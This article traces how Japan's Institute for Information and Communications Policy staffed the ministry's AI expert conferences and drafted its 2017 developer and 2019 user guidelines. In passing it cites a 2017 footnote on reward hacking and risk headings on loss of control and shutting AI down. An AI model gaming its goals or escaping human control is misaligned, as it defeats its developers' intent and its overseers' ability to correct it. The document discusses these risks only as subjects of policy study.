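# Japan's Institute for Information and Communications Policy and the government's AI governance reports

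## The institute, its people and the work of a secretariat

The Institute for Information and Communications Policy (IICP, 情報通信政策研究所) is a research and training body inside Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省). MIC is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting, local government, elections and official statistics. In AI governance, the institute is known for work that began in February 2016, when it convened a conference of outside experts on "AI networking", the building of information and communications networks that have AI systems as components. A larger successor, the AI Network Society Conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), followed in October 2016. It produced Japan's first guidelines for AI developers, a draft of July 2017, and the country's first guidelines for AI users, in August 2019. These were forerunners of the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and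 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) have issued jointly since April 2024.

An office that convenes a panel, prepares its papers and drafts its reports may shape the result a great deal, or it may do little more than arrange meetings and take minutes. How much influence the institute had depends on what kind of body it is, who worked there, and what a secretariat does in a Japanese ministry.

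The organisation chart in MIC's *Operations Guide for FY2024 Edition* (2024) lists the institute under "Institutes and other organizations", next to a college for local government officials and an institute for statistical research and training. The chart shows only bodies set up by a law or a cabinet order, so the institute has its own legal basis, but that does not make it independent. Its director attends ministry meetings as one of the ministry's officials, and many of its staff come from other ministry posts and go back to them.

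The institute does basic research on information and communications policy and trains the officials who administer that field, according to a guide to the ministry's work (MIC, 2023). The guide's example of current research is the use of the metaverse and other virtual spaces. The entry does not mention AI, although the guide appeared seven years after the first conference.

MIC founded the institute in April 2003 as a specialist body for medium- to long-term research, as its then director Nobuyuki Tajiri (田尻信行) recalled in *巻頭言*, the foreword to the first issue of its journal. The institute does its research and training at separate sites. *学術雑誌のご紹介* (2019), a flyer for the journal, gives the research department's address as the eleventh floor of Central Government Building No. 2 in Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government quarter. The 2016 conference met in the ministry's own conference room on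 the seventh floor of the same building. The training site is in Kokubunji, in the west of Tokyo, where new recruits spend part of their first month and officials moving to a new post can take one of about twenty specialised courses, according to *研修制度*, MIC's account of its training system.

The journal, 情報通信政策研究 (*Information and Communications Policy Research*), dates from November 2017. It publishes invited papers, refereed submissions, and commentaries on new communications laws by the officials who drafted them. By November 2019 it had published one special issue on AI networking and another on privacy in the age of AI and connected devices. An online predecessor published 48 papers between July 2010 and fiscal 2015. The institute also set up a study group on communications law in November 2010 and, as MIC announced in *Organizing Study Group on Information and Communications Economics*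 (2021), one on economics in September 2021. The institute therefore already had some experience bringing academics together on policy subjects and publishing their work when it took up AI.

### How an expert conference works

MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）* (2018), the two-page charter as revised in October 2018, makes the AI Network Society Conference a conference of the institute's director, who names the chair, the vice-chair and the advisers beforehand. An annex lists the other members, but the charter does not specify who chose them. Since the director convened the conference and the institute's research department administered it, we can infer that officials very probably drew up the list, perhaps after consulting the chair.

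Once the conference exists, the chair formally controls it. The chair calls and presides over meetings, invites outside speakers, and may set up subgroups and choose their members. An earlier version of the charter, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）* from after July 2017, let the chair create only subcommittees. The 2018 revision added a second kind of subgroup (検討会), and the conference's AI Governance Committee is one of these. Meetings are open by default, and the handouts are posted on MIC's website. If the chair closes a meeting, a summary is normally published afterwards.

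In October 2018 the conference had 43 members, counting the chair and vice-chair. Professors made up the largest group. Other members included heads or senior executives of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google's Japanese arm, and a few consumer representatives. Eleven observers, two of them from METI, came from other parts of government and from public research bodies. A panel of that size needs someone to prepare a draft for it.

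In one line, the charter assigns the conference's 庶務, or general administration, to the institute's research department. The papers of the 2016 conference suggest that this covered more than clerical work. According to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 ３分科会合同会合 議事概要* (2016), the minutes of a joint session of three subcommittees on 23 May 2016, the members heard two guest speakers. The secretariat (the officials who serve a panel) then explained how it proposed to combine the subcommittees' discussions, and an exchange of views followed. In June the secretariat presented MIC's *事務局説明資料* (2016), a packet containing an outline of the final report and drafts of its five chapters. The institute's name is on the cover of the draft first chapter.

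The most direct evidence of who drafted the report is that officials put a draft of every chapter before the members, who then responded. Individual members may still have supplied passages for the later chapters, which dealt with jobs, measures of well-being and risk scenarios for robots. The panel had specialists in those subjects, and the ministry probably had few. The May minutes don't show what the members changed. They cover the exchange of views in a single sentence, which names no speaker and records no objection.

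The cover of the interim report of 15 April 2016, the 2016 conference's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), lists the conference of experts as the author, though officials drafted a good part of it. Officials also condensed the report into a slide summary, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), which has the same date and main title but went out under the institute's name. Eleven days later the report was on the agenda of a standing subcommittee that advises MIC on technology. Masaki Fukuda (福田雅樹), head of the institute's research department, presumably presented it, since he is the only person from the institute in the attendance list of MIC's *情報通信審議会 情報通信技術分科会（第１１７回）議事録* (2016).

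The AI conferences' reports bound nobody. The ministry's formal route for advice is the Information and Communications Council (情報通信審議会), which MIC's chart lists among bodies with a basis in law or cabinet order. The minister puts a question to the council, and it returns an answer. According to an official's account to members in MIC's *情報通信審議会 情報通信政策部会 総合政策委員会（第１１回）議事録* (2023), the council set up a committee within two weeks of one such question, dated 30 September 2021, and gave a first answer in June 2022, which the ministry then used in its budget request for fiscal 2023. The AI conferences took their terms of reference from a charter instead of a minister's question. Reports like theirs gain force when someone with authority takes them up, as the communications minister did with part of the interim report at a G7 meeting within two weeks of its publication.

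The secretariat's daily work seems to be much the same on either route. At that council committee's meeting in February 2023, one of MIC's bureaus provided the secretariat, and the institute's director only attended. The official in charge, Takamura (高村), told the members that the points on the slides were the secretariat's own first thoughts and that he hoped they would overwrite them. His team had also picked the background facts, and he asked for better ones. One meeting is thin evidence for a general practice, but it suggests that ministry officials ordinarily framed the questions, chose the facts and wrote the first draft, which members were free to rewrite. It also suggests that the institute was not exercising a special power when it did the same for AI.

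### Directors and researchers

The names of the institute's directors come from attendance lists and one signature. These show who held the post on a given day, but not when each director was appointed.

| Date | Director | Head of the research department |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2016 | | Masaki Fukuda (福田雅樹) |
| 23 May 2016 | Motooka (元岡) | Fukuda |
| About November 2017 | Nobuyuki Tajiri (田尻信行) | |
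| 1 February 2023 | Kozo Ibata (井幡晃三) | |
| 14 April 2023 | Ibata | |
| 30 October 2023 | Hayashi (林) | |

Tajiri's date is that of the journal's launch because the foreword he signed is undated. Ibata was still in office at the council committee's April session, as MIC's *情報通信審議会 情報通信政策部会 総合政策委員会（第１７回）議事録* (2023) confirms. Hayashi had replaced him by the joint session of the AI conference and its governance committee recorded in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第25回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第21回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2023). The director is unidentified for 2015, for 2018 to 2022 and for the time since October 2023. The gap from 2018 to 2022 is the most awkward because it covers the whole period in which the conference wrote its guidelines for users. The only identified head of the research department, which did the drafting, is Fukuda, in the spring of 2016.

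Three chief research officers (主任研究官) worked under Fukuda in May 2016: Yoshida (吉田), Ogawa (尾川) and Satoshi Narihara (成原慧). *成原 慧*, a page in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants, lists Narihara as an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo's graduate school of information studies in fiscal 2013 and 2014, a visiting researcher there in 2015 and 2016, and an associate professor of law at Kyushu University from 2017. The page omits his post at the institute, but the May 2016 minutes list him there, while he was still a visiting researcher in Tokyo. Osamu Sudo (須藤修), who chaired the 2016 conference, was a professor at the same University of Tokyo graduate school.

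Within about a year and a half, Fukuda made a similar move, from running the office that drafted the reports to sitting on the panel that discussed them. By the time of the charter that followed the July 2017 report, he was a professor of law at Osaka University and a member of the AI Network Society Conference and both its subcommittees.

Some people also held titles at the institute without being regular officials. They included two of the 36 members of the panel of outside experts, though neither man chaired anything. MIC's *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化影響評価検討会議（ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議） 第１回 議事概要* (2016) lists Tatsuya Kurosaka (クロサカタツヤ), who attended the first meeting in February 2016 as a member, as a consulting fellow of the institute. The roster in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016) lists Tsutomu Sasaki (佐々木勉) as a special senior researcher there. Kurosaka later sat on the subcommittees of the panel's successor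 with a post at Keio University.

Fukuda and Narihara both worked on *AIがつなげる社会* ("The society that AI connects"), a 2017 book on law and policy in the age of AI networks. Its six parts are an overview, research and development, the circulation and use of data, privacy and security, the basic rules of society, and human beings. The contributors base their arguments on concrete scenarios of AI use. They discuss the upheaval in jobs, the routine collection of personal information, AI in election campaigns, and who should have rights and bear responsibility when an AI system or a robot acts.

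The book came out of an academic project whose summary, *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, overlaps heavily with the 2016 conference's interim report. Both sort the effects of AI under the same headings (public services, daily life, industry) and divide the risks into systems that fail to work as they should and systems that infringe people's rights. Their shared ideal is a "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会). The summary adds a short theory of governance, in which innovative research and fair competition are preconditions and the purposes are to protect users and to keep harm from spreading to third parties and society. Some of the same people were behind the book and the ministry's framework, so the book is not independent academic support for that framework.

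Fukuda kept using the framework at Osaka University. In his 2022 research summary there, *ＡＩネットワークのガバナンスの在り方*, he sorts the risks of AI networks under ten headings, nine of which correspond to the conference's ten from April 2016. The remaining one, lack of user literacy, replaces harm to consumers. His examples are also more sober. Under loss of control, the 2016 slides listed runaway systems, superintelligence and the singularity, whereas Fukuda's 2022 example is a system that becomes hard to control because it interacts with other systems.

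### Rotation and memory

MIC's account of its training system tells recruits to expect a new post about every two to three years. Personnel notices show that the institute's staff are part of this rotation. In April 2019, while the AI conference was finishing its guidelines for users, the head of the institute's general affairs division moved to a regional telecommunications bureau and an official from that bureau replaced him or her, according to MIC (2019). In April 2024, a senior instructor moved to a regional bureau and a planning officer came from the same bureau, according to a notice from MIC (2024). That July, Miyuki Sato (佐藤美幸) came from a regional bureau to head general affairs and training, according to a second MIC notice (2024). An official named Sato still held the post in March 2026, when three outside academics approved how the institute was run, according to MIC's *令和７年度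 情報通信政策研究所管理・運営業務評価委員会 議事概要* (2026). Another instructor moved to a regional post in July 2026, according to a notice from MIC (2026).

All of these were posts in administration or training. The evidence on staff turnover in the research department is indirect. Fukuda and Narihara both had university chairs or lectureships by 2017, and the directorship changed hands at least three times between 2016 and 2023, the last time within about six months. If people in the research department also moved every two or three years, few of them would have worked on more than two or three of the conference's reports from first outline to publication.

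It is hard to say whether the reports suffered, because nobody has compared the ones experienced staff drafted with the ones newcomers drafted. A newcomer may rely on the previous year's text, and categories from 2016 may survive because no one in the office remembers why they were included or feels entitled to drop them. The institute could counter this by hiring someone like Narihara, whose knowledge of information law could not have come from ministry postings, but that remedy was also temporary because he left.

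Many of the members stayed for years. Sudo, who chaired the 2016 conference, is still listed as chair in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026), the roster of 7 August 2026. Of the 25 members, 19 already belonged in October 2018, and nine had sat on the 2016 conference. An official who joined the secretariat in, say, 2021 would have known the history of the text far less well than the panel did, which ought to have strengthened the members' position. But some of the people who knew that history had started out on the officials' side. Fukuda is one of the 19. A member named Narihara, surely the same man given how rare the name is, attended the governance committee in December 2024, according to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第28回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第24回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). By then a bureau of the ministry had taken over the secretariat in which he once worked.

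## From the first AI conference to the draft guidelines for developers, 2015 to 2017

The institute was involved in a call for principles on AI research eight months before its first AI conference. In February 2015 MIC set up a study group at the institute on the future of increasingly intelligent information and communications technology (ICT), according to MIC's *Report 2015* (2015), the English abstract of the group's report. Jun Murai (村井純), a dean at Keio University, chaired the group. The other eleven members included the heads of NTT Data, Intel's Japanese subsidiary and Preferred Networks, a machine-learning firm in Tokyo.

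The institute's director, Izumi (泉), presented the draft report to the group's members on 12 June 2015, according to the minutes of the group's fifth meeting (2015). A state vice-minister opened the meeting and senior officials from other parts of MIC attended, so people higher up were already paying attention.

The institute's name is also on the cover of the Japanese summary, MIC's *インテリジェント化が加速するICTの未来像に関する研究会 報告書(2015) 概要版* (2015). The summary calls for basic principles for research and development, using Asimov's three laws of robotics as a comparison. It says more concrete guidelines might, for example, require that people have final control over what an artificial intelligence does, that systems withstand cyberattacks and attacks on their sensors, and that privacy be secure. On the same page, it warns that countries too cautious about ethics will fall behind. The guidelines that came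 out two years later still reflected both the wish for principles and the fear of discouraging developers.

### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

The 2016 conference took up the study group's recommendations. Its original name referred to assessing the impact of ICT becoming intelligent. According to the conference's final report, *報告書 2016* (2016), the members decided at the first meeting to concentrate on AI networking, and at the second they made that the conference's formal name. The term emphasises the connections between systems, as one would expect from a telecommunications ministry.

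The interim report of 15 April 2016 divides AI networking into four stages, adapted from the 2015 study group's work, and assigns ten types of risk to them. The table follows the institute's slide summary of that report.

| Stage | What happens | Risks that first appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each AI supports people on its own, for example over the internet | Security, accidents, crime, privacy, consumers' rights, opacity |
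| 2 | AIs form networks and adjust to one another automatically within each field of society | Failures of the network system |
| 3 | AI networks draw out people's latent physical and mental abilities | Human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 4 | People and AI networks coexist | Loss of control, democracy and government |

The conference's ideal for the fourth stage was the "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会, abbreviated WINS). The name relies on the distinction between 知 (knowledge) and 智 (wisdom), two characters with the same reading. In the conference's definitions, data are fragments of fact, information is data combined to have meaning, and knowledge is a systematic store of both. Intelligence, which a machine can have, is the function that analyses all three to create more of them. Wisdom is the human ability to use that intelligence to deal with things. In the Wisdom Network Society,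 people use AI networks to link their wisdom and so cooperate across distance in every field.

The final report also distinguishes "people and AI networks coexist", which describes a state of affairs, from "people coexist with AI networks", which makes people the ones who act. The conference meant the second, and the phrase "human-centred" in the later guidelines comes from this distinction. The ideal is too broad to rule much out, but the members warned in a footnote that if people joined through AI networks stopped pursuing happiness individually, their ideas of happiness might become more alike.

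The conference assessed benefits by projecting changes in each field from the 2020s to the 2040s. It estimated that AI networking would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output by 2045. The estimate counts only direct effects, such as greater efficiency and more valuable products, but it includes the effects of robots, big data and connected devices as well as AI. It deserves little weight because it is a single figure for a date 29 years away.

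The conference treated risk qualitatively. It wanted to prevent harms whose likelihood and size were predictable. For uncertain risks, it wanted several scenarios and arrangements for responding quickly.

Risks to privacy, for example, grow with each stage. At stage one, a system collects personal data in ways people cannot see, so they lose control over the data. It may also infer their beliefs, their health or what they will do next. At stage two, the risk is greater because AIs are connected, presumably since what one system infers can then reach others. At stage three, the network may also be linked to the human brain. The interim report's agenda addresses these risks with studies of privacy impact assessments and of privacy protection built in at the design stage. It treats three settings separately: robots that intrude on private life, analysis of personal data, and brain-machine interfaces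 that expose data about the brain. Under one of the report's proposed principles, developers should take care that their systems do not infringe anyone's privacy.

The scheme usefully links each worry to a piece of policy work, but the slides give no likelihood or scale of harm for any of the ten types. Some of the staging is also doubtful. For example, voter manipulation, which comes under democracy and government, could happen before stage four.

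In the final report of 20 June, the members discussed employment. They thought AI networks could technically replace knowledge work as well as routine tasks, leaving people with creative work, management and hospitality. They also observed that, for the moment, the threat to a worker's job came from other people using AI. The list of issues for further study grew from 14 in April to 20 in June, with principles for research and development first both times.

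### Eight principles at Takamatsu

In April the conference had proposed eight such principles, modelled on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. Two weeks later, on 29 and 30 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi (高市早苗), Japan's communications minister, chaired the G7 ICT ministers' meeting in Takamatsu. She handed out a one-page English paper, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which lists the eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

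The ministers did not adopt the principles. According to the final report, Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries, with help from the OECD and other bodies, lead an international discussion on the social, economic and ethical issues of AI networking, including how to draw up development principles. The other countries agreed. Of the meeting's three published documents, only a collection of cooperative actions mentions future principles for developing networked AI. In her New Year message (Takaichi, *平成29年総務大臣年頭所感*, 2017), Takaichi accurately wrote that she had put forward the principles and that the participants had supported taking the international discussion further.

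It is less clear how binding the principles were meant to be. A press report from Tokyo two weeks before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), described rules with which developers "will have to comply". In her paper, Takaichi asked more mildly for a framework that researchers would take into account. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a MIC slide presentation, calls the proposal "non-regulatory and non-binding". Those words are not in Takaichi's paper, though she may have used them when she spoke. But the interim report had left for study what hard law and soft law (published rules without legal force) should each cover, so the ministry had probably not settled the question by the spring of 2016.

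Although the expert panel's reports were not binding, its proposal soon became government policy in Japan. By 2 June the cabinet had included the work on AI principles in its IT strategy and its growth strategy, and the IT strategy's timetable assigned it to MIC and the Cabinet Office.

### The AI Network Society Conference

The larger successor conference first met on 31 October 2016, according to the secretariat's progress report of January 2017. Osamu Sudo stayed on as chair, and two subcommittees did the detailed work. Susumu Hirano (平野晋), a professor at Chuo University and a member of the New York bar, led the subcommittee on development principles. Hideaki Shiroyama (城山英明) of the University of Tokyo led the subcommittee on the effects of AI networking.

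The rosters in MIC's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), an overview of the draft report of June 2017, list 37 people on Hirano's subcommittee. The members include professors, practising lawyers, and executives from the technology companies that sat on the main conference, such as NEC and IBM Japan, so large companies had a say in the guidelines well before the public comments.

On 13 December 2016 the institute's research department, acting as the conference's secretariat, set the agenda for the planned guidelines in an issues paper. Its eleven headings ranged from definitions to what users of AI networks should bear in mind. One heading was a provisional "principle of collaboration", which was not among the eight Takamatsu principles. The conference took public comments on the issues until the end of January 2017.

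In March the ministry tried its ideas on a foreign audience at a two-day forum at the University of Tokyo. The programme published by Nikkei (日本経済新聞, 2017) lists Edward Felten, until recently a technology adviser in the White House; Greg Corrado, a co-founder of Google Brain; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk; and officials from the OECD and the European Parliament. Two of the institute's researchers were on panels, one on benefits and one on risks. The ministry's overview of the draft report sums up the discussion as favouring a non-regulatory, non-binding approach in which developers explain themselves. The ministry hosted the forum, chose the speakers and wrote the summary, so this is weak evidence of an international consensus, though it does show that the ministry was leaning towards this approach.

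### What the draft asked of developers

On 28 July 2017, MIC announced the conference's Report 2017, which included the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions. The announcement, MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), credits the institute with holding the conference but lists a division of the ministry's Global ICT Strategy Bureau as the contact. Most of the officials supporting the drafting came from the institute, including six of the seven on the attendance list for the two subcommittees' joint meeting on 20 July.

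The draft's stated purpose was to protect users, keep harm from spreading and bring about a human-centred Wisdom Network Society by increasing the benefits of AI systems and limiting their risks. Its basic philosophies included sharing the guidelines as non-binding soft law, staying neutral between technologies, and avoiding excessive burdens on developers. The draft had no penalties or enforcement body.

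A "developer" is anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a company that provides services with a system it developed itself. A company that builds on someone else's AI is a user in relation to that supplier. "AI" covers software that can change its own outputs or program during use, through learning or similar processes, and any system that contains such software. Read strictly, this definition might exclude a model that stops learning before release, though the drafters probably did not intend that.

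The table below compares the nine principles with the eight from Takamatsu. The middle column draws on the explanations in the June 2017 overview, since each principle is one sentence long.

| Principle, July 2017 | What it asks of a developer | Takamatsu, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together: share relevant information, follow international standards, open up interfaces, license essential patents fairly | Absent |
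| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgments, within reason for the technology and its use | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour |
| Controllability | Try to test control beforehand and, as far as the technology allows, attend to supervision by people or by other trustworthy AI | Ensure that people can control the system |
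| Safety | Take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through actuators (parts that act on the physical world) or other devices | Take care not to endanger life or body |
| Security | Pay attention to security, test it beforehand and build it in during development | Ensure robustness and dependability |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe anyone's privacy; assess the risk beforehand and build protection in | Take care not to infringe anyone's privacy |
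| Ethics | Respect human dignity and autonomy; try to prevent unfair discrimination that comes from biased training data | Respect human dignity and autonomy |
| User assistance | Take care to offer timely information, usable interfaces and chances to choose, and make use easier for vulnerable people | Take care to assist users and offer them choices |
| Accountability | Make efforts to inform users about the technology and to hear from those affected | Accomplish accountability to users and others |

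The 2017 draft kept all eight headings from 2016 but weakened several of the verbs. Developers were now to "pay attention" to transparency, controllability and security rather than "ensure" them, and to make efforts towards accountability rather than accomplish it. The explanation of transparency adds that the principle does not envisage disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data. But the draft also extended the safety principle to cover property, and its advice on discrimination gave the ethics principle some practical content.

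The new principle, collaboration, is the one that most clearly reflects the work of a telecommunications ministry. The interim report had treated interconnection as a matter of fair competition, outside the eight principles, and the secretariat's December paper included it as a possible principle. It is unknown whether an official or a member first suggested making it one.

### Objections and replies

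MIC summarised the main comments from each round and printed its replies beside them. The summaries do not identify the commenters, though the content often suggests they were companies or working researchers. MIC's replies to the comments on the issues paper (2017) show that this first round led to the most changes.

The conference at first planned to leave "AI" undefined because researchers disagreed on a definition. Commenters argued that, without one, software developers would not know whether the guidelines applied to them and would become timid, so the conference supplied a definition. Others pointed out that the maker of a piece of AI software cannot guarantee the safety of every system that uses it, and the drafters changed the principles to apply to whole systems rather than software.

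The drafters had already planned to exempt work in closed spaces such as laboratories. When commenters objected that much research now ran on cloud services, the drafters extended the exemption to well-secured sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

The conference made its biggest concession on enforcement. The consultation material had suggested, as one way to make the principles effective, that an independent body could certify AI against them using information that developers volunteered. Critics replied that this would discourage free development. The conference deleted the suggestion, explaining that readers might mistake it for a compulsory public scheme. Certification was the only mechanism in these exchanges by which an outsider would have checked a developer's claims. The draft instead proposed that standards bodies publish recommended models.

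Several commenters doubted that the principles were achievable. One said controllability was unrealistic because nobody knew whether people could always shut an AI down safely. The reply was that developers should do what the technology allows and then account for the limits, since the principles were not standards to meet. This is a reasonable description of the state of the art in 2017, but it also means that a developer could satisfy the controllability principle by explaining candidly why control was incomplete.

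The conference changed almost nothing about which AI and which people the guidelines would cover. In the second round of comments, on the draft report of June 2017, critics wanted artificial general intelligence left out. They argued that it was a distant prospect and that covering it now could restrict the freedom to do research for no present gain. MIC's draft replies to the comments on the draft report (2017) give seven reasons for keeping it in, including that experts disagreed on when it would arrive, that the line between specialised and general AI was hard to draw, and that the public was worried about precisely this kind of system. The drafters added only a sentence promising continued discussion of the definition. They had the stronger argument, because a guideline meant to last should not depend on a forecast that experts could not agree on, and including general AI in a non-binding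 text did little harm.

Researchers also asked for an exemption, or for a separate guideline on advanced research. The conference refused both requests, saying that research and development now take place together. One commenter added that a fully disconnected environment was impractical for a university laboratory. The conference replied that the draft did not forbid connected research and only expected those who did it to bear the principles in mind. It also clarified that if experimental subjects gave informed consent to limited explanations or to the use of their data, the developer had paid due attention to the principles concerned.

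One commenter wanted stricter rules, under which AI must remain a tool, must not carry weapons and must not copy itself. The conference declined to write prohibitions. It pointed instead to the ethics principle, whose explanation refers to international humanitarian law, and to the controllability principle. A footnote there, well informed for a government document of 2017, warned of reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal in a way that defeats its developer's intention.

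The privacy reply shows that the three settings from the interim report had changed. The draft's explanation mentions the peace of private life, personal data and the secrecy of communications. The secrecy of communications, a traditional concern of telecommunications law, has replaced brain data.

The argument over definitions continued after the July 2017 draft. In May 2018, Preferred Networks told a Cabinet Office panel working on its own AI principles that "AI" had no fixed meaning. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the company wrote that if the panel meant intelligent information systems in general, it had to specify which systems each discussion was about, because the answers would differ greatly. The same objection applies to the 2017 draft, which defined the software it covered but applied the same nine principles to systems as different as a care robot and a loan-scoring program.

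### Paris, and the OECD principles of 2019

The ministry quickly began presenting the draft abroad. The G7 ministers' statement at Turin in September 2017 cited it as an example of the exchanges that had followed the Takamatsu meeting. On 26 and 27 October, the OECD and MIC held a conference on AI in Paris for about 300 people, where Sudo described the Japanese conference and Hirano presented the draft, according to MIC's *人工知能技術戦略フォローアップ* (2018). In May 2019, the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles.

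A chronology of the ministry's work on AI rules, in MIC's slides for the JAIPA Cloud Conference, correctly places the OECD Recommendation after the Japanese draft. Japan very probably helped to get general AI principles onto the OECD's agenda. It had asked for OECD involvement from the start, paid attention to the OECD for eighteen months, and presented a complete text to an OECD audience a year and a half before the Recommendation.

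Influence on the wording is harder to establish. The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Much of this overlaps with the nine Japanese principles, but the OECD could have found the shared themes in several places. By the end of 2016 the engineers' association IEEE had published a long discussion paper on ethical AI design, and the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles were circulating before the July draft. Collaboration, the most distinctively Japanese principle, did not become one of the OECD's five. Some of the similarity also comes from the OECD's influence on Japan, because the 2016 conference had used the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as models. Only the OECD's drafting papers could show whether any particular phrase came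 from Japan.

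## Guidelines for users and reports built on interviews, 2018 to 2022

The Draft R&D Guidelines did not apply to most organisations that would handle AI, such as a bank that bought a loan-scoring system. Because some AI keeps learning while in use, even a careful developer could not settle everything before release. The conference also wanted businesses and the public to adopt AI, which its members thought depended on trust.

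The Conference toward AI Network Society published draft principles for users in July 2018, according to its *Report 2021* (2021). In November its AI Governance Committee, chaired by Susumu Hirano, began turning them into guidelines. Under the committee's rules, the institute's research department again served as secretariat. The Utilization Guidelines came out on 9 August 2019 as an attachment to that year's report, and the conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) includes them.

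### Ten principles for users

| Principle, August 2019 | What a user should do | Closest principle for developers, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper utilization | Use AI within a suitable scope and divide the work sensibly between people and AI | None |
| Data quality | Pay attention to the quality of the data from which the AI learns | None |
| Collaboration | Attend to how AI systems work together, and to risks that grow when they connect | Collaboration |
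| Safety | Take care that AI does not harm life, body or property | Safety |
| Security | Pay attention to security | Security |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe anyone's privacy | Privacy |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | Respect both | Ethics |
| Fairness | Watch for bias in the AI's judgments and for unfair discrimination | Ethics, in part |
| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments | Transparency |
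| Accountability | Make efforts to account to those affected | Accountability |

The guidelines no longer have separate headings for controllability and user assistance, presumably because these are mainly the job of developers. Most of the verbs are as mild as in 2017. The guidelines are meant to encourage users to act voluntarily, according to *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines*, a web summary by We Count, a Canadian project on inclusive design.

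The guidelines classify users by what they do with AI. An AI service provider offers AI services to others, a business user uses AI in its own work, and a consumer user uses it outside business. Data providers, who supply the data a system learns from, are a separate group. A company can belong to several classes. Most of the advice is for service providers and business users, with some remarks for consumers.

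Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications. It is a business user, and under the principle of proper utilization it has to decide where a person should make the judgment. A detailed commentary published with the guidelines offers five criteria, which the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* (2022) lists again:

- what rights and interests the decision affects;
- how reliable the AI is compared with a person;
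- how much time there is for a person to decide;
- how capable the people deciding are likely to be;
- how much protection the subject of the decision needs, which is greater for one person's application than for a mass of applications sent by an AI.

The company should have a recruiter check at least the rejections, because a rejection can affect someone's livelihood, and recruiters are used to judging applications and usually have days to do it. Under the transparency principle, the company would also keep a log of inputs and outputs and work out with its supplier what explanation a rejected applicant might need. Under the fairness principle, it would check whether results differ between men and women.

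SoftBank described a similar arrangement to the conference in November 2021, in which staff check all new-graduate applications that the AI rejects. SoftBank may well have adopted this check out of caution, without relying on the guidelines.

### The Cabinet Office's principles

On 29 March 2019, four months before the Utilization Guidelines, the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a council at the Cabinet Office had drawn up. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 『報告書2019』* (2019) lists its seven principles: human-centredness; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Some, such as education and fair competition, are largely tasks for the state and have no counterpart among the ten principles for users.

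*Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, as reproduced by Digital Watch, has a separate heading for principles of research, development and utilization, which businesses were to set for themselves. The Utilization Guidelines were explanatory notes to help them do that. Some of the same people worked on both documents. Osamu Sudo chaired both the ministry's conference and the Cabinet Office's council, and Hirano sat on the council.

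By 2022 the conference was describing both of its guidelines as embodying the Social Principles. That is fair for the Utilization Guidelines, but the Draft R&D Guidelines came out 20 months before the Social Principles, so the description fits them only in retrospect.

### From drafting principles to collecting practices

The OECD adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 did so in June. The conference concluded that international work was moving from writing principles to applying them, and its chair, Sudo, began inviting organisations to describe what they were doing and what obstacles they faced. According to MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2020), the press release for the first report based on these interviews, he heard from people "enthusiastic" about the safe and reliable use of AI.

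The 2020 report came out on 21 July. The institute's *The Conference toward AI Network Society 2020 Report (Outline)* (2020) doesn't state how many organisations were interviewed, but they included Fujitsu, NTT Data, OKI and IBM Japan. The questions varied by type of user. Developers and service providers discussed how to put principles into practice, business users discussed obstacles, and a third set of questions concerned consumers, especially older and disabled people. Some companies had set up internal committees with outside members to examine their use of AI.

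The conference concluded that companies needed checklists based on their principles, so that different people would judge projects in the same way and others could verify the result. It also wanted insurers to develop products that compensate people for damage from AI. The proposal filled a gap in the two guidelines, which treat accountability mainly as a duty to explain. The same report contained scenarios for about 2025 and 2035. In the medical scenario, the members worried that doctors might not understand an opaque system well enough to obtain a patient's informed consent. In the scenario on self-driving cars, they worried that a hacked vehicle could affect others through the network.

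For the report of 4 August 2021, the conference heard 23 presenters between November 2020 and April 2021. They were 18 companies, two professors, the city of Aizuwakamatsu, a national research institute and the research laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster. Their accounts were often concrete:

- Fujitsu Laboratories described a credit-risk model whose accuracy fell from 91% to 69% within a year because the incoming data had changed. Its tool for automatic repair brought accuracy back to 89%.
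- NTT Data, which was handling about 300 AI projects, had a quality check of about 80 items. In one project, staff found that the team had built the model with data unlike those it would meet in operation.
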